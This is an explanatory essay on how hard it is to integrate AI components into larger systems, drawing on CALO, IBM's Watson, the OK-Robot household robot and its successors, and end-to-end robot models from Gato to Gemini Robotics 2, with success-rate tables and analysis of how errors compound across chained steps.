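None of these products was the single assistant in the original plan, which would have handled all of a person's office work and kept learning for years. Siri reached far more people than a research prototype could, but as a phone assistant with a much smaller job. Hundreds of researchers working for five years were therefore not enough to deliver the whole system with the methods of the time. We can't tell from CALO how much of the difficulty was integration, because DARPA was also paying for new science, and many groups were still inventing their parts while others tried to combine those parts.

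### Watson's first attempt with published parts

*Jeopardy!* is an American quiz show whose clues cover almost any subject and often involve wordplay. Contestants have about three seconds to decide whether to answer, and they lose money if they are wrong. Ferrucci (2013), who led the Watson project, recalled that his group finished a feasibility study at the end of 2006 and estimated that a computer could reach champion level in three to five years. Most people at IBM doubted it was possible.

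IBM already had a question-answering system, PIQUANT, which a team of four had worked on for six years. It was among the top five or so in TREC, a public competition for such systems. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes a four-week effort to adapt it to the quiz. On 500 past clues, PIQUANT got 13% right. Even on the 5% of clues where it was most confident, it got fewer than half right. A second system, from Carnegie Mellon University, scored below 15%, although it had answered 45% of one year's TREC questions with the help of web searches.

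The team's next attempt was close to the 2023 commenter's proposal. Its capable specialists spent many months programming algorithms from the research literature and putting them into a standard sequence of steps, from analysing the question to choosing an answer. The additions had no significant effect on the quiz or on the older TREC questions. The team also had trouble finding examples of anyone getting comparable performance from a published result in a different system. This is the most direct evidence in either project against the idea that published techniques are ready to use as components.

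The team then changed nearly everything, including its measures of success and the way its members worked together. In the last quarter of 2007 it adopted a new design called DeepQA. The researchers moved out of their private offices into one shared room, and a few who couldn't adjust left. According to Ferrucci, about a dozen scientists joined at first and the team grew to 25. The team assumed that no single algorithm would solve the problem, so its members developed competing algorithms, and the system learned from data how to combine the results.

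### One clue through Watson

Ferrucci and colleagues explain Watson using clues such as "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", whose answer is Richard Nixon.

Watson first analyses the clue, using several programs to work out its grammar and pick out names, dates and relations. The programs also look for the focus, which is the part the answer would replace (in this case "He"), and for a word that gives the type of answer, such as "maneuver" in a clue about chess. A pronoun gives little information about the type. The team found 2,500 different answer types in a sample of 20,000 clues, and the 200 most common covered less than half of the clues, so writing special rules for each type would have been of limited use.

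Next, Watson searches its stored encyclopedias, news articles and other texts, because the project's rules allowed no web access during play. It collects several hundred candidate answers, which here include Nixon and Gerald Ford, the president who pardoned him. Quick tests then reduce the list to about 100.

For each remaining candidate, Watson searches again for evidence. One passage it finds is "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." More than 50 programs score such evidence in different ways. One counts the words that the clue and the passage share, giving rare words more weight, and another looks for matching sequences, such as the date. Both score Ford and Nixon almost equally. A third compares who did what to whom, and it scores Nixon higher because he received the pardon. Others check facts such as dates, so for a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the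 system could rule out Thoreau, who was born in 1817, in favour of Cervantes.

Finally, Watson merges different names for the same answer, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and combines their scores. The team trained this last step on past questions with known answers to set how much each scorer should count. Watson uses separate models for different kinds of question, because a scorer that helps with plain facts may be useless for a rhyming puzzle. It then ranks the answers, estimates how likely each is to be right, and uses that estimate to decide whether to press the buzzer.

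Watson could use unreliable parts because no single scorer made the final decision, whereas a chain needs every step to succeed. Watson's third scorer could correct for the two that failed to tell Ford from Nixon.

### From two hours to a few seconds

The team measured Watson by how often it was right on the clues it chose to answer.

| System | Clues attempted | Attempts correct | Time per clue |
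|---|---|---|---|
| PIQUANT after four weeks' adaptation | 100% | 13% | Ignored in this test |
| Watson, end of 2008 | 70% | About 70% | 2 hours |
| Watson, 2010 | 70% | About 85% | Usually 5 seconds or less |

The first row is not directly comparable with the others, because PIQUANT had to answer every question. Between the second and third rows, Watson's wrong answers fell from about 30 in every 100 attempts to about 15. Past winners of the show typically answered 40% to 50% of the clues and got 85% to 95% of those right, so by 2010 Watson was in their range. It won 64% of its practice games against former contestants that year. Progress was slowing by then, because the remaining errors were either very hard or specific to a few clues.

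The cut in answering time came mostly from hardware. Watson could score its candidate answers independently of one another, so a specialist team spread the work over more than 2,500 processor cores. Dividing the original two hours by 2,500 gives just under three seconds, and the actual time was three to five seconds. The team needed software to send work to all those processors and collect the results, but it did not have to make the algorithms thousands of times more efficient.

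To test the system, the team also ran more than 5,500 experiments in three years, each taking around 2,000 processor-hours. Some errors were easy to notice but took work to fix. Given a clue about what the *New York Times* had announced the end of in 1918, with an exclamation point, an early version answered "a sentence" instead of "World War I". In response, the researchers improved how the system weighed dates, among other things.

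On 14 January 2011, Watson beat two human champions in a match that aired a month later. The work had taken almost four years, within the range the feasibility study had predicted.

### Moving Watson to other tasks

In mid-2008, IBM and Carnegie Mellon tested whether DeepQA could handle the TREC questions. They added components for recognising TREC's answer types, taken from two older systems built for TREC, PIQUANT and the Carnegie Mellon system, and retrained the final scoring. Adding the components took only a few weeks. DeepQA's accuracy on TREC rose from about 35% to over 60%, while both older systems scored below 50%. When the team repeated the test in 2010, accuracy rose from 51% to 67%.

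Some components that had failed on the quiz therefore became useful in a better design, and people added them in weeks rather than years. This supports the view that integration can speed up once a good framework exists. But TREC closely resembled the quiz, since both used questions with short factual answers that a computer could look for in text.

Adapting Watson to medicine required a larger change. By 2013, Ferrucci and his team were working on a system for diagnosis and treatment. They wanted it to propose several possible answers, show a doctor the documents behind each one, and ask for details of the patient's symptoms or history that would help choose between them. The quiz version did none of this, because it only had to name one answer and decide whether to bet on it. Ferrucci described work in progress and gave no results from patients, so his account is evidence of how much the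 team had to add, but not of whether the new system worked.

A quiz also comes with thousands of old questions that have agreed answers. In medicine, the right answer may become clear only after weeks of treatment, and sometimes never does. The few weeks that the TREC adaptation took are therefore a poor guide to how long a useful medical system would take to build.

### Why joining the parts took years

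The number of possible interfaces grows much faster than the number of parts. A system with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 possible interfaces, because each part could connect to n − 1 others and each interface joins two parts. If every part connects only to a shared hub, there are only n interfaces.

| Parts | Possible direct interfaces | Interfaces with a shared hub |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 45 | 10 |
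| 100 | 4,950 | 100 |

Real systems seldom need every possible direct interface, so the middle column is an upper limit. Both projects used hubs to stay well below it. CALO's hub was the knowledge base with its shared ontology, and Watson's was a common format in which components recorded candidate answers and scores.

A hub helps only if the components interpret the data passing through it in compatible ways, and CALO needed more shared definitions for this than Watson did. CALO's components had to share definitions of people, projects, meetings and so on. For Watson, Ferrucci and colleagues found that forcing existing components into one type system was not the best way to integrate them, so they had each component translate the answer type into its own terms. This was possible because all of Watson's components helped find and judge answers. CALO could not have combined a calendar and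 an email program by averaging their scores, because the two programs do different jobs.

Hubs also don't prevent one part's errors from becoming another part's input. In Watson, the right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of questions. For most of the other 15%, the later stages had only wrong answers to evaluate, and better scoring could not produce a right one. At best, they could give those answers low confidence so that Watson would not answer.

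Watson also took longer to build because the team could judge a component only by testing it inside the whole system. Many of its techniques overlapped, so the benefit of any one algorithm changed as colleagues added others. A new scorer might repeat what two existing ones did, or become useful only after someone improved the search. The team therefore kept measuring how each technique affected the final result, which accounts for many of its 5,500 experiments. CALO's researchers had no equally simple way to measure whether an assistant had become more helpful.

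### The case that integration can be fast

Watson can also support a more optimistic view. A core team of about 20 people brought it to expert level in roughly three years. This is about 60 person-years, a fifth of the low estimate for CALO above. If so few people could combine more than a hundred techniques that quickly, a decade looks too long for a well-run project with a clear target.

The clear target probably explains much of the difference. The team could automatically test whether each proposed change to Watson improved its score on past clues. IBM and the show's producers also kept the task narrow by excluding clues that used pictures or sound or needed spoken instructions from the host, so the team didn't need to add vision or hearing. A general system would need many abilities at once, and its builders would have no single score for measuring whether a change had helped overall.

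The four-year figure also leaves out earlier work. Four people had already spent six years on PIQUANT, and before the project began, Ferrucci had helped develop the software framework that connected Watson's components. Including PIQUANT's six years brings the total to about ten. This isn't enough to confirm the commenter's figure, since the attempt to adapt PIQUANT failed and Watson's team inherited experience more than finished code. But leaving out the time a project's builders spent gaining experience can make the project look much faster.

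On this evidence, a few years is a reasonable estimate for combining imperfect parts into a narrow system when a good automatic test is available. The commenter's estimate of a decade for a general system is plausible but may be too short, because CALO did not reach its narrower goal in five years. However, both projects used much weaker components than are available now, and a single trained network can replace some of the parts that their engineers had to connect by hand.

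The projects also suggest where AI help would have saved time. Faster programming would have shortened the months Watson's team spent on published algorithms, but mainly because they would have found out sooner that the approach didn't work. An AI that could study the errors, suggest a change and run the next test would have helped far more. But the 5,500 experiments used about 11 million processor-hours, or roughly six months of continuous work for 2,500 cores, so a fast takeoff would still have required more hardware or fewer experiments. Extra computing would have helped CALO less, because its researchers needed to see how people used an assistant over weeks or months of real work.

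## A household robot built from off-the-shelf models

By 2023, researchers could download trained models for recognising objects, working out how to grip them, and matching pictures with phrases. These models are close to the parts the 2023 commenter listed, and much stronger than anything the CALO and Watson teams had. In *OK-Robot*, Liu, Orru and colleagues (2024) combined several such models, without retraining any of them for the task, into a robot that fetches objects in people's homes.

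The team, from New York University and Meta, wanted to know why household robots still did badly when recognition, navigation and grasping had all become fairly mature. The winner of a 2023 competition for robots that find and move objects named in ordinary language succeeded only 33% of the time.

### From a phone video to a finished errand

OK-Robot runs on Stretch, a wheeled robot with one arm and a two-fingered gripper. A person must first film the room with an iPhone, which takes less than a minute. The phone also records its own position and its distance from what it films. In each frame, an object detector called OWL-ViT looks for about 200 kinds of household item, and a second model, Segment Anything, traces their outlines. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, describes each object as a list of numbers. Ordinary software then puts these descriptions into a three-dimensional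 map made of 5-centimetre cubes. This map, which serves as the robot's spatial memory, takes less than five minutes to build and doesn't change afterwards.

When someone asks for an object, CLIP turns the phrase into numbers of the same kind, and the software picks the cube that matches best. If someone asks for a red bottle on a white rack, the software finds the ten best matches for the bottle and the fifty best for the rack, then chooses the bottle closest to a rack.

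The robot then has to decide where to stand. It must be close enough for the arm to reach the object, but it also needs room to move the gripper and some distance from the furniture. The team wrote a formula that weighs these aims at each point on the floor, and a standard path-finding algorithm plans the route.

When the robot arrives, it takes a new picture. A grasping model called AnyGrasp proposes collision-free grips on everything in view, and another program outlines the requested object so that the robot can discard grips on anything else. It favours horizontal grips among those that remain, because they still work if the camera and arm are slightly out of alignment. The gripper slows down as it gets closer, to avoid knocking over light objects.

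Finally, the robot looks up the destination in the same memory, drives there, measures the height of the chair, sink or bin, and releases the object just above it. On average, the robot completed its first errand less than ten minutes after the team entered an unfamiliar home.

Much of the team's own work went into the rules that connect the models, such as where to stand and which grip to prefer. The team also had to choose between models, because good published results did not guarantee that a model would work on this robot. Contact-GraspNet, a grasping model trained on a fixed camera view of a table, produced no meaningful grips from a moving camera. In lab tests, AnyGrasp did almost 50% better than the next best option, a simple rule for gripping objects from above. Watson's team had met the same problem with published algorithms, but the robot team had a usable alternative for each step.

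Segment Anything came out in 2023 and the OK-Robot paper appeared in January 2024, so combining the final set of parts took at most about a year. Some team members had already built a similar robot memory in 2022, which gave them a head start. A year is far less than the commenter's decade, but OK-Robot can only move objects from one place to another, which is far from a general system. People combined the parts, so the project provides little evidence about whether AI could have done it.

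### Success and failure in ten homes

Liu and colleagues tested the robot in ten homes in New York. In each home, they chose 10 to 20 objects that were already there and had a language model describe each one, so that the experimenters couldn't choose convenient wording. The robot completed 58.5% of 171 attempts.

The team then tidied each home twice, clearing away clutter and moving objects to where the robot could reach them. They also left out objects with ambiguous descriptions or obvious problems, such as being too slippery. Success rose to 82.4% in the tidied homes. Part of this increase came from leaving objects out, since the last round included only about half as many as the first.

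| Stage that failed | Before tidying | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and reaching the object | 15% | 12% | 4% |
| Picking it up | 25% | 16% | 13% |

The percentages are shares of all attempts in a round. Errors in dropping the object account for the remainder, between 1% and 2% of attempts before tidying.

Across all three rounds, the most common cause of failure was the memory returning the wrong object (9.3% of attempts), followed by unsuitable grips (8.0%) and hardware trouble (7.5%). Many errors arose at the interface between two components. The memory failed on "grey eye glass box" but succeeded on "grey eyeglass box", and it found a container of French fries only when the request used "fast-food" instead of the name McDonald's. AnyGrasp was not designed for Stretch's gripper, so it sometimes proposed grips the arm couldn't reach. Other failures were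 purely physical. For example, the fully extended arm can lift only one kilogram, which rules out a full bottle of dish soap.

### How errors multiply along a chain

OK-Robot cannot detect errors, so one failed step ends the attempt. If steps fail independently, their success rates multiply, as in the earlier example of ten components. If each step works 90% of the time, a four-step task succeeds 66% of the time (0.9⁴) and a ten-step task 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

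Allowing one retry per step raises each step's success rate from 90% to 99%. A step then fails only if both tries fail, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time.

| Steps in the chain | No retries | One retry per step | One retry per step, but the robot notices only half its failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 96% | 80% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 57% |

The middle column assumes that the robot notices every failure, can still try again, and is as likely to succeed on the second try as on the first. But some failures, such as dropping a glass on the floor, make a second try impossible.

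Multiplying the steps' success rates can give too low an estimate when failures are correlated. If every step fails on the same 10% of objects and works on all the others, each step succeeds 90% of the time, and so does a chain of ten. Retrying wouldn't help in this case. OK-Robot's records include failures that look like this. The robot couldn't pick up a wallet, a plastic bowl or a bag of trail mix, and it failed with all three again after the first round of tidying.

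Multiplying the success rates of the steps can also overestimate how well the whole robot will work, if engineers test each step under better conditions than the previous step leaves behind. For example, a navigation program tested alone counts as successful if it stops beside a table, even if the arm can't reach the object from there.

Multiplying the steps' success rates always gives the overall rate if each one covers only the attempts that reached that step. Before the rooms were tidied, OK-Robot found and reached the object in 85% of attempts, picked it up in about 71% of those, and delivered about 98% of what it picked up. The product is about 59%, which matches the measured rate apart from rounding. If the robot had noticed each failed grip and tried once more, with the same 71% chance of success, the overall rate would have been about 76%.

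### A memory that changes

OK-Robot's map went out of date as soon as someone moved something. *DynaMem* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with a map that the robot updates as it drives. If the camera sees through a spot where the map shows an object, the software deletes that part of the map. When the robot can't find what someone asked for, it explores, whereas OK-Robot would have gone to the closest match, perhaps a blue cup when someone had asked for a red one.

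DynaMem otherwise followed OK-Robot's design and used the same grasping model, so their results are closely comparable. In three rooms where the researchers kept moving objects, DynaMem completed 70% of 30 requests and OK-Robot completed 30%. OK-Robot failed in 53.3% of attempts because it couldn't find a moved object, compared with 6.7% for DynaMem.

The success rate was lower in real homes. In two New York apartments, DynaMem completed 9 of 17 trials. Four of the eight failures came from navigation, three from handling the object and one from placing it. In two of the navigation failures, the robot stopped in an unsuitable place for picking up the object.

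Cho, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *BINDER*, found a different weakness in such maps. Rebuilding a detailed map can take from tens of seconds to minutes, so robots do it only at intervals and may drive past the object they are looking for. BINDER adds a second model that monitors video continuously and signals whether to carry on, adjust the movement or make a new plan. The team reports substantially higher success rates than earlier systems in three real environments where objects moved during the task. However, the second model is another part to connect, which adds possible interfaces, as extra parts did in CALO and Watson.

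### Noticing errors and recovering from them

*ANCHOR* (Jiang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the transition from navigation to grasping. Its four-legged robot has an arm and adjusts its position before reaching for an object, using a model of where the arm can move freely. After each action it checks the result, for example by using the current in the gripper's motor to help determine whether the gripper is holding anything. If a grip fails, the robot looks again and retries on the spot. It makes a new plan only if retrying fails or the object has moved out of reach.

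For comparison, the team adapted OK-Robot to the same machine. This version had the same perception and navigation, but it didn't adjust its position and tried each grip only once. The team ran 20 trials at each of three difficulty levels.

| Task | Adapted OK-Robot | ANCHOR |
|---|---|---|
| Object in view and within reach | 80% | 85% |
| Object out of sight | 55% | 75% |
| Object out of sight, then moved or hidden during the task | 25% | 55% |
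| All levels | 53.3% | 71.7% |

Without recovery, ANCHOR's overall rate fell to 55.0%, so most of its advantage depended on recovery. The full system was slower, averaging 3.1 minutes per task instead of 2.4. Both systems used the same perception and navigation, so the gain of 18 percentage points came mostly from making the parts work together better.

ANCHOR recovered from 20 of the 28 errors it detected. The other eight can explain at most eight of its 17 failed attempts, so it apparently missed the problem in at least nine. One likely cause, which Jiang and colleagues mention, is that the robot sometimes mistook one object for another with a similar surface. If it gripped the wrong object firmly, there was no failed grip to detect.

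*OmniNav* (2026) also reports a gain of 20 points over an adapted OK-Robot when the robot has to search and travel. But its baseline figures match those in *ANCHOR*, so it shouldn't count as a second, independent test.

Recovery helps more when things go wrong more often. In *RoboDexVLM* (2025), recovery raised a system's success rate on a simple fruit-sorting task from 90% to 96.67%. That is slightly below the 99% that one independent retry would give, though the difference could be chance. Under disturbance, recovery raised success from 20% to 96.67%. The same system completed 85% of tasks that involved opening a lid when it could use its memory, compared with 20% when it couldn't.

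### Longer tasks

On *EMMOE* (2025), a benchmark of household tasks, the hardest tasks were open-ended ones with many steps. One of its examples shows how a chain of skills can fail even if each skill works. A robot tries to put an object in a fridge, but the door is closed. It then can't open the door because its hand is full. It should have opened the fridge before picking anything up, and better gripping would not have fixed that mistake in the order of steps.

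Extra steps don't always lower the success rate. The modular robot in *FrankenBot* (2025) picked up a block in 9 of 10 tries, and also succeeded in 9 of 10 when it had to pick up and stack blocks. An earlier system, VoxPoser, had 7 successes at picking up but 5 when it also had to stack. But FrankenBot succeeded at pouring tea in only 5 of 10 tries, and its average success rate over ten tasks was 73%.

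Recovery remains useful in robots that run on jointly trained models instead of separate parts. *Recova* (October 2026) adds recovery skills to such a model. In real-robot tests, success averaged 87.5% after the model was trained on each task. On a benchmark of four kinds of task, Recova averaged 64.9%, almost 27 points above the best earlier method. It scored lowest on picking things up and placing them, the kind of task closest to OK-Robot's errand, with 40.5% against 32.0% for the best alternative. These scores aren't comparable with OK-Robot's 58.5%, because the objects, rooms and robots were different, but they don't suggest that the basic errand is solved.

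Current AI also serves more as a component of these systems than as their designer. ANCHOR uses the language model GPT-5.1 to translate a request into the formal language of a planning program, but people chose the four actions the planner can use (find, align, grasp and place) and designed the checks between them. The survey *Towards General Embodied Intelligence* (Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes combining structured knowledge, such as databases of facts, with large neural models as an open bottleneck, because the two represent and update information differently. These projects would be a natural place to see AI doing most of the integration in robotics, but the accounts of OK-Robot and ANCHOR credit the designs to people.

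### Whether slow robotics counts against near-term AGI

Readers of Conjecture's 2023 post disagreed about what robots' unreliability implies. The reader who had pointed out that robots' mistakes break things thought the unreliability might be a sign that AI still lacked something fundamental. Language and image models had made enormous progress by then, but people still couldn't trust their output without supervision. If this reader was right, robots share a weakness with all current AI, and it does more damage in their case.

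Another reader replied that the main threat from AGI comes from reasoning and planning, so robotics could be a distraction. This reader accepted that highly capable robots would be evidence that AGI was near, and that their absence was therefore some evidence against it. But the reader objected to people who see a clumsy robot and conclude that machines aren't very smart, and also thought that unreliability might make AI more worrying overall.

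Someone else suggested that an AI with superhuman social skills might not need robots, because it could get people to act for it. The reply was that the AI would still need good spatial reasoning to predict the effects of their actions.

A longer dispute was about whether movement is harder than thought. One participant, arguing from biology, said that people underestimate motor coordination because the brain handles it unconsciously. As a test, this participant asked for one robot that could play football, dance a tango in a crowded room and clean an unfamiliar building, even if it did them all badly. Another participant held that machine control was already far more accurate than chatbots but had to meet a much higher standard. Using purely illustrative figures, this second participant put control at 99.99% accuracy when it needed 99.99999%, and chatbots at about 80%. The second participant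 had already blamed slow progress on a shortage of robots, and later also blamed a shortage of robot data.

High reliability matters because the chance of failure grows with each step. To complete ten steps without retries 99% of the time, a system needs each step to work 99.9% of the time. The same is true of office work and programming, but mistakes there are usually easier to undo. A program that fails a test can run again in seconds, while a robot may have to search for the object it dropped. Slow progress in robotics is therefore weaker evidence about AI that works only on computers, as long as that AI can tell when it has made a mistake.

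OK-Robot's failures are also hard to separate into errors of thinking and errors of movement. Hardware problems on the robot, which Liu and colleagues describe as affordable, caused 7.5% of attempts to fail, but the memory returned the wrong object more often. ANCHOR improved mainly by detecting errors and choosing what to do next. Weak arms and poor grips affect only robots and can be ignored if AGI needs no body, but an AI that works only on a computer can still retrieve the wrong item and continue without detecting the error.

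## Robot models that replaced separate parts with one trained network

OK-Robot connected finished models with hand-written rules. Other teams have used end-to-end training, in which one network learns to go from raw input to final output, so that there are fewer separate parts to join. Gato, which the 2023 commenter cited as a reason to think AGI might be close, was trained this way. Its abilities are therefore weak evidence that engineers can build a general system by assembling existing components.

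### How Gato turns everything into one sequence

Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, describe Gato as a single transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which are small pieces of data, and predicts the next one. The DeepMind team converted each kind of data into tokens in its own way:

- Text became word pieces, each with a number below 32,000.
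- Images became squares of 16 by 16 pixels, in reading order.
- Button presses became whole numbers from 0 to 1,023.
- Continuous values, such as joint angles and motor forces, became one of 1,024 levels, numbered from 32,000 upwards.

For a robot arm, each step in the sequence consists of the camera images, the arm's position, a separator and the next movement. Gato produces the numbers for that movement one at a time, and ordinary software converts them into a command. After the arm moves, the cameras supply new images and the cycle repeats. Gato was trained to predict only text and actions, not the next image. This training did not directly require the model of three-dimensional space that the commenter hoped to find in other papers.

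Gato learned 604 tasks, 596 of which involved controlling something, mostly in video games and simulations. The other eight were collections of text and captioned images. The network has about 1.2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), because a larger one would have been too slow to control a real robot. Training took about four days on 256 of Google's specialised chips. It used roughly 4 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations (FLOP), estimated by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token.

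The control data came mainly from specialist AI agents, most of them trained on a single task. DeepMind recorded these agents at work, kept the better attempts and trained Gato to imitate them. Separate systems, such as a Pac-Man player and a block stacker, therefore had to be trained first, but they did not have to be connected to each other.

### What Gato could and couldn't transfer

Gato scored at least 50% on more than 450 tasks, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the specialist's score. It matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games, while a network of the same design and size trained only on Atari did so on 44. Learning everything else seems to have reduced Gato's skill at Atari, at least at this size.

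To test how well Gato could learn unfamiliar tasks, Reed and colleagues left four tasks out of training, then trained a smaller version of Gato on a limited number of demonstrations of each. They compared it with versions trained beforehand on less data or none. Earlier training on the full mixture of data gave the best results on two tasks, swinging up a pole and a simulated assembly job. On a third, collecting apples in a simulated 3D world, it was no better than earlier training in similar worlds alone. On the fourth, an Atari boxing game, a network with no earlier training did best.

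*Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), an outside review of the field, concluded that Gato sometimes transferred knowledge and beat a specialist most of the time. But an advantage over a network trained from scratch could come entirely from practice on similar tasks. We can conclude that training on captions or board-like puzzles helps with motor control only if Gato beats a network trained only on related control tasks, and it clearly did so on two of the four tasks.

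Gato's result on a real robot was more impressive. All of its stacking data showed a red block going on a blue one, and the team wanted it to put blue on green. After 500 demonstrations, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes to collect, Gato succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained from scratch on the new demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts. But Gato had already seen about 15,700 real stacking attempts, or about 87 hours at 20 seconds each, and the team had added simulated demonstrations of the new task. The test shows only that stacking experience carries over to a different stacking task, which is a much weaker result than learning an unfamiliar task.

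Gato also had very little working memory. Its context window held 1,024 tokens, and two full-size camera images take up 128 of them, so the window would cover less than half a second of robot control. When running Gato, the team extended the window with a technique that carries some information forward. Even so, Gato couldn't learn a new task just from watching a demonstration, because a full demonstration didn't fit.

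DeepMind's next system of this kind was closer to the self-improvement in the criticality argument. *RoboCat* (2023) describes an agent that controls several types of robot arm and receives its goal as a picture of the finished arrangement. People gave it 100 to 1,000 demonstrations of a new task, it practised, and the resulting data went into training the next version. This was a feedback loop, but people supplied the demonstrations that started each round, so it isn't evidence that the loop could sustain itself. *RoboCat* also began with a ready-made part, a separately trained network that compresses images into tokens.

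### SayCan, PaLM-E and RT-2

Google's robotics researchers moved from separate parts to a single network in about fifteen months. In April 2022 they presented SayCan, which paired a language model with a library of robot skills such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the apple". The language model estimated how useful each skill would be as the next step towards the user's request. Separately trained models estimated the chance that the skill would work from where the robot was. SayCan multiplied the two numbers and carried out the skill with the highest product.

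Suppose someone has spilled a drink. The language model might give "pick up the sponge" 0.6 and "find a sponge" 0.3. If no sponge is in view, the chances of success might be 0.05 and 0.9. The products are 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot goes looking for a sponge first. (The numbers are invented.)

The team tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. It chose a correct plan for 84% of them and completed 74%. Without the estimates of what would work, it chose correct plans for only 67%. In a real office kitchen, 81% of its plans were correct, but the robot completed only 60% of the instructions. SayCan is close to what the commenter had in mind, since it joined a finished language model to separately trained skills. But developing those skills took a lot of work, as operators steered ten robots for eleven months to record 68,000 demonstrations.

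SayCan's language model never received the camera image. PaLM-E, which Google published in March 2023, converted images into the same internal form as words, so its language model could take both as input. Its largest version had 562 billion parameters and combined an existing language model with an existing vision model. Training on robot tasks together with general image and language tasks produced better robot plans than training on each robot task alone. But PaLM-E's plans were still text, and separate programs had to turn them into movement.

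Joint training also damaged some of the language model's existing abilities. The smallest PaLM-E lost about 87% of its score on tests of language generation, while the largest lost about 4%. Gato's lower Atari results suggest a similar problem. Engineers who train one network don't have to build interfaces by hand, but its abilities can interfere with one another. In PaLM-E, using a much larger network greatly reduced this interference.

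RT-2, from July 2023, removed the separate movement program. The researchers divided each component of a movement, such as how far the hand should go left, into 256 numbered steps. They then trained existing vision-language models to produce these numbers as if they were words, using a mix of image and text data from the web and demonstrations collected from 13 robots over 17 months. Such models are called vision-language-action models, or VLAs.

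In about 6,000 trials, RT-2 had a 62% success rate on unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, compared with 32% for the previous model. It could also follow instructions that its robot data didn't cover, such as moving a can to a picture of a named celebrity. This is better evidence of transfer than Gato's, because the robot's behaviour drew on knowledge from the web. However, RT-2 used that knowledge to decide where to apply motions that people had already demonstrated, not to produce new ones. Its largest version could choose only one to three actions a second.

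### Later models and what they cost

After RT-2, other teams built VLAs from models they could download. OpenVLA (2024), an academic project with 7 billion parameters, learned from 970,000 robot demonstrations pooled from many laboratories. Training took two weeks on 64 graphics processors and used at most about 2.4 × 10²² FLOP. Training Meta's Llama 2, the language model inside OpenVLA, had already used roughly 8 × 10²² FLOP by the six-operations rule, so most of the computation behind OpenVLA went into a component its builders got for free.

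Physical Intelligence, a robotics company in San Francisco, tested a model called π0.5 in homes that were absent from its training data. Its April 2025 report describes a wheeled robot that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in jobs lasting up to about 15 minutes. The training data included about 400 hours collected with such robots in roughly 100 places, along with data from other robots and the web. With that many training locations, π0.5 did about as well in a new place as a model trained there. This is progress on the problem OK-Robot faced in unfamiliar homes, although OK-Robot needed no new training.

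### Gemini Robotics 2

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. According to Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, it can control a whole humanoid robot, where earlier versions moved only the upper body for work at a table. In one demonstration, the humanoid Apollo 2 walks to a table, picks up a watering can and puts it in a bin on a low shelf. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* notes that the same trained model ran Apollo with two kinds of hand and also a two-armed robot with simple grippers. It collects the company's success rates:

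| Robot | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo, Inspire hands | Pick up an object from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | From a table | 68.4% |
| | From the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo, five-fingered SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Screw one in | 36% |
| | Tie a trash bag | 44% |
| | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Franka Duo, two-fingered grippers | General picking and placing | 74.2% |
| | Precise insertion | 89.6% |

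DeepMind ran these tests itself, and Humanoid Guide points out that the release included no independent ones. Even so, a company would be unlikely to invent results this uneven, since the same network unscrews a bulb nine times in ten but usually fails to screw one in.

Robot models still handle new movements less well than new instructions or surroundings. For the previous generation, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports task progress on a scale from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.83 in conditions like those in its training, 0.81 when only the appearance of the scene changed, 0.76 with unfamiliar instructions, 0.70 with unfamiliar tasks, and 0.54 when the task called for unfamiliar actions. RT-2 had the same weakness in 2023, which suggests that robots learn much more from web data about what to move than about how to move it.

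Adapting a model to a new robot now takes much less data, but the adapted model still often fails. Parada reports that the smaller On-Device 2 model can learn to control a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), shows that success rose with more data to 53.3% on one new robot and 75.6% on another, compared with 6.7% and 33.3% for the previous version. The card also lists limited ability to handle tasks unlike those in training.

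By November 2026 a newer version, Gemini Robotics 2.5, was sorting metal brackets into trays on working production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) gives a success rate of 96%, again the company's figure. Apptronik, which makes the robot, said the models had improved a great deal in a few weeks of extra training. Much of the 96% may therefore come from specialising. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports that Parada, DeepMind's head of robotics, said developers have to choose between maximum accuracy in particular scenarios and a broad range of tasks. It also quotes a colleague who expected the last 4% to be difficult. A model that succeeds 96% of the time at one factory job is still some way from a component that a builder could rely on in a general system.

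### The parts that remain

Although RT-2 put planning and movement into one network, most leading systems in 2026 have separated them again.

| System | What the main network does | What stays separate |
|---|---|---|
| SayCan (2022) | Suggests the next step in words | Skills, estimates of what will work |
| Gato (2022) | Chooses actions from images and text | The robot arm's own motion controller |
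| PaLM-E (2023) | Plans in words from images | Movement |
| RT-2 (2023) | Chooses movements from images and words | The robot arm's own motion controller |
| Gemini Robotics 2 (2026) | Turns images and words into movement | A second model for planning |

Gemini Robotics 2 uses a vision-language model called ER 2 as its planner. Hansen and Xu (2026) explain in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that it talks with people, works out the steps and then "hands off motor execution" to a separate action model. Developers can connect a different action model, or ordinary navigation software, by listing it as a tool. In one demonstration, ER 2 steers Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot this way. ER 2 is based on an existing model. That model is apparently Gemini 3.5 Flash, since Google DeepMind (2026) refers readers to its documentation for ER 2's limitations.

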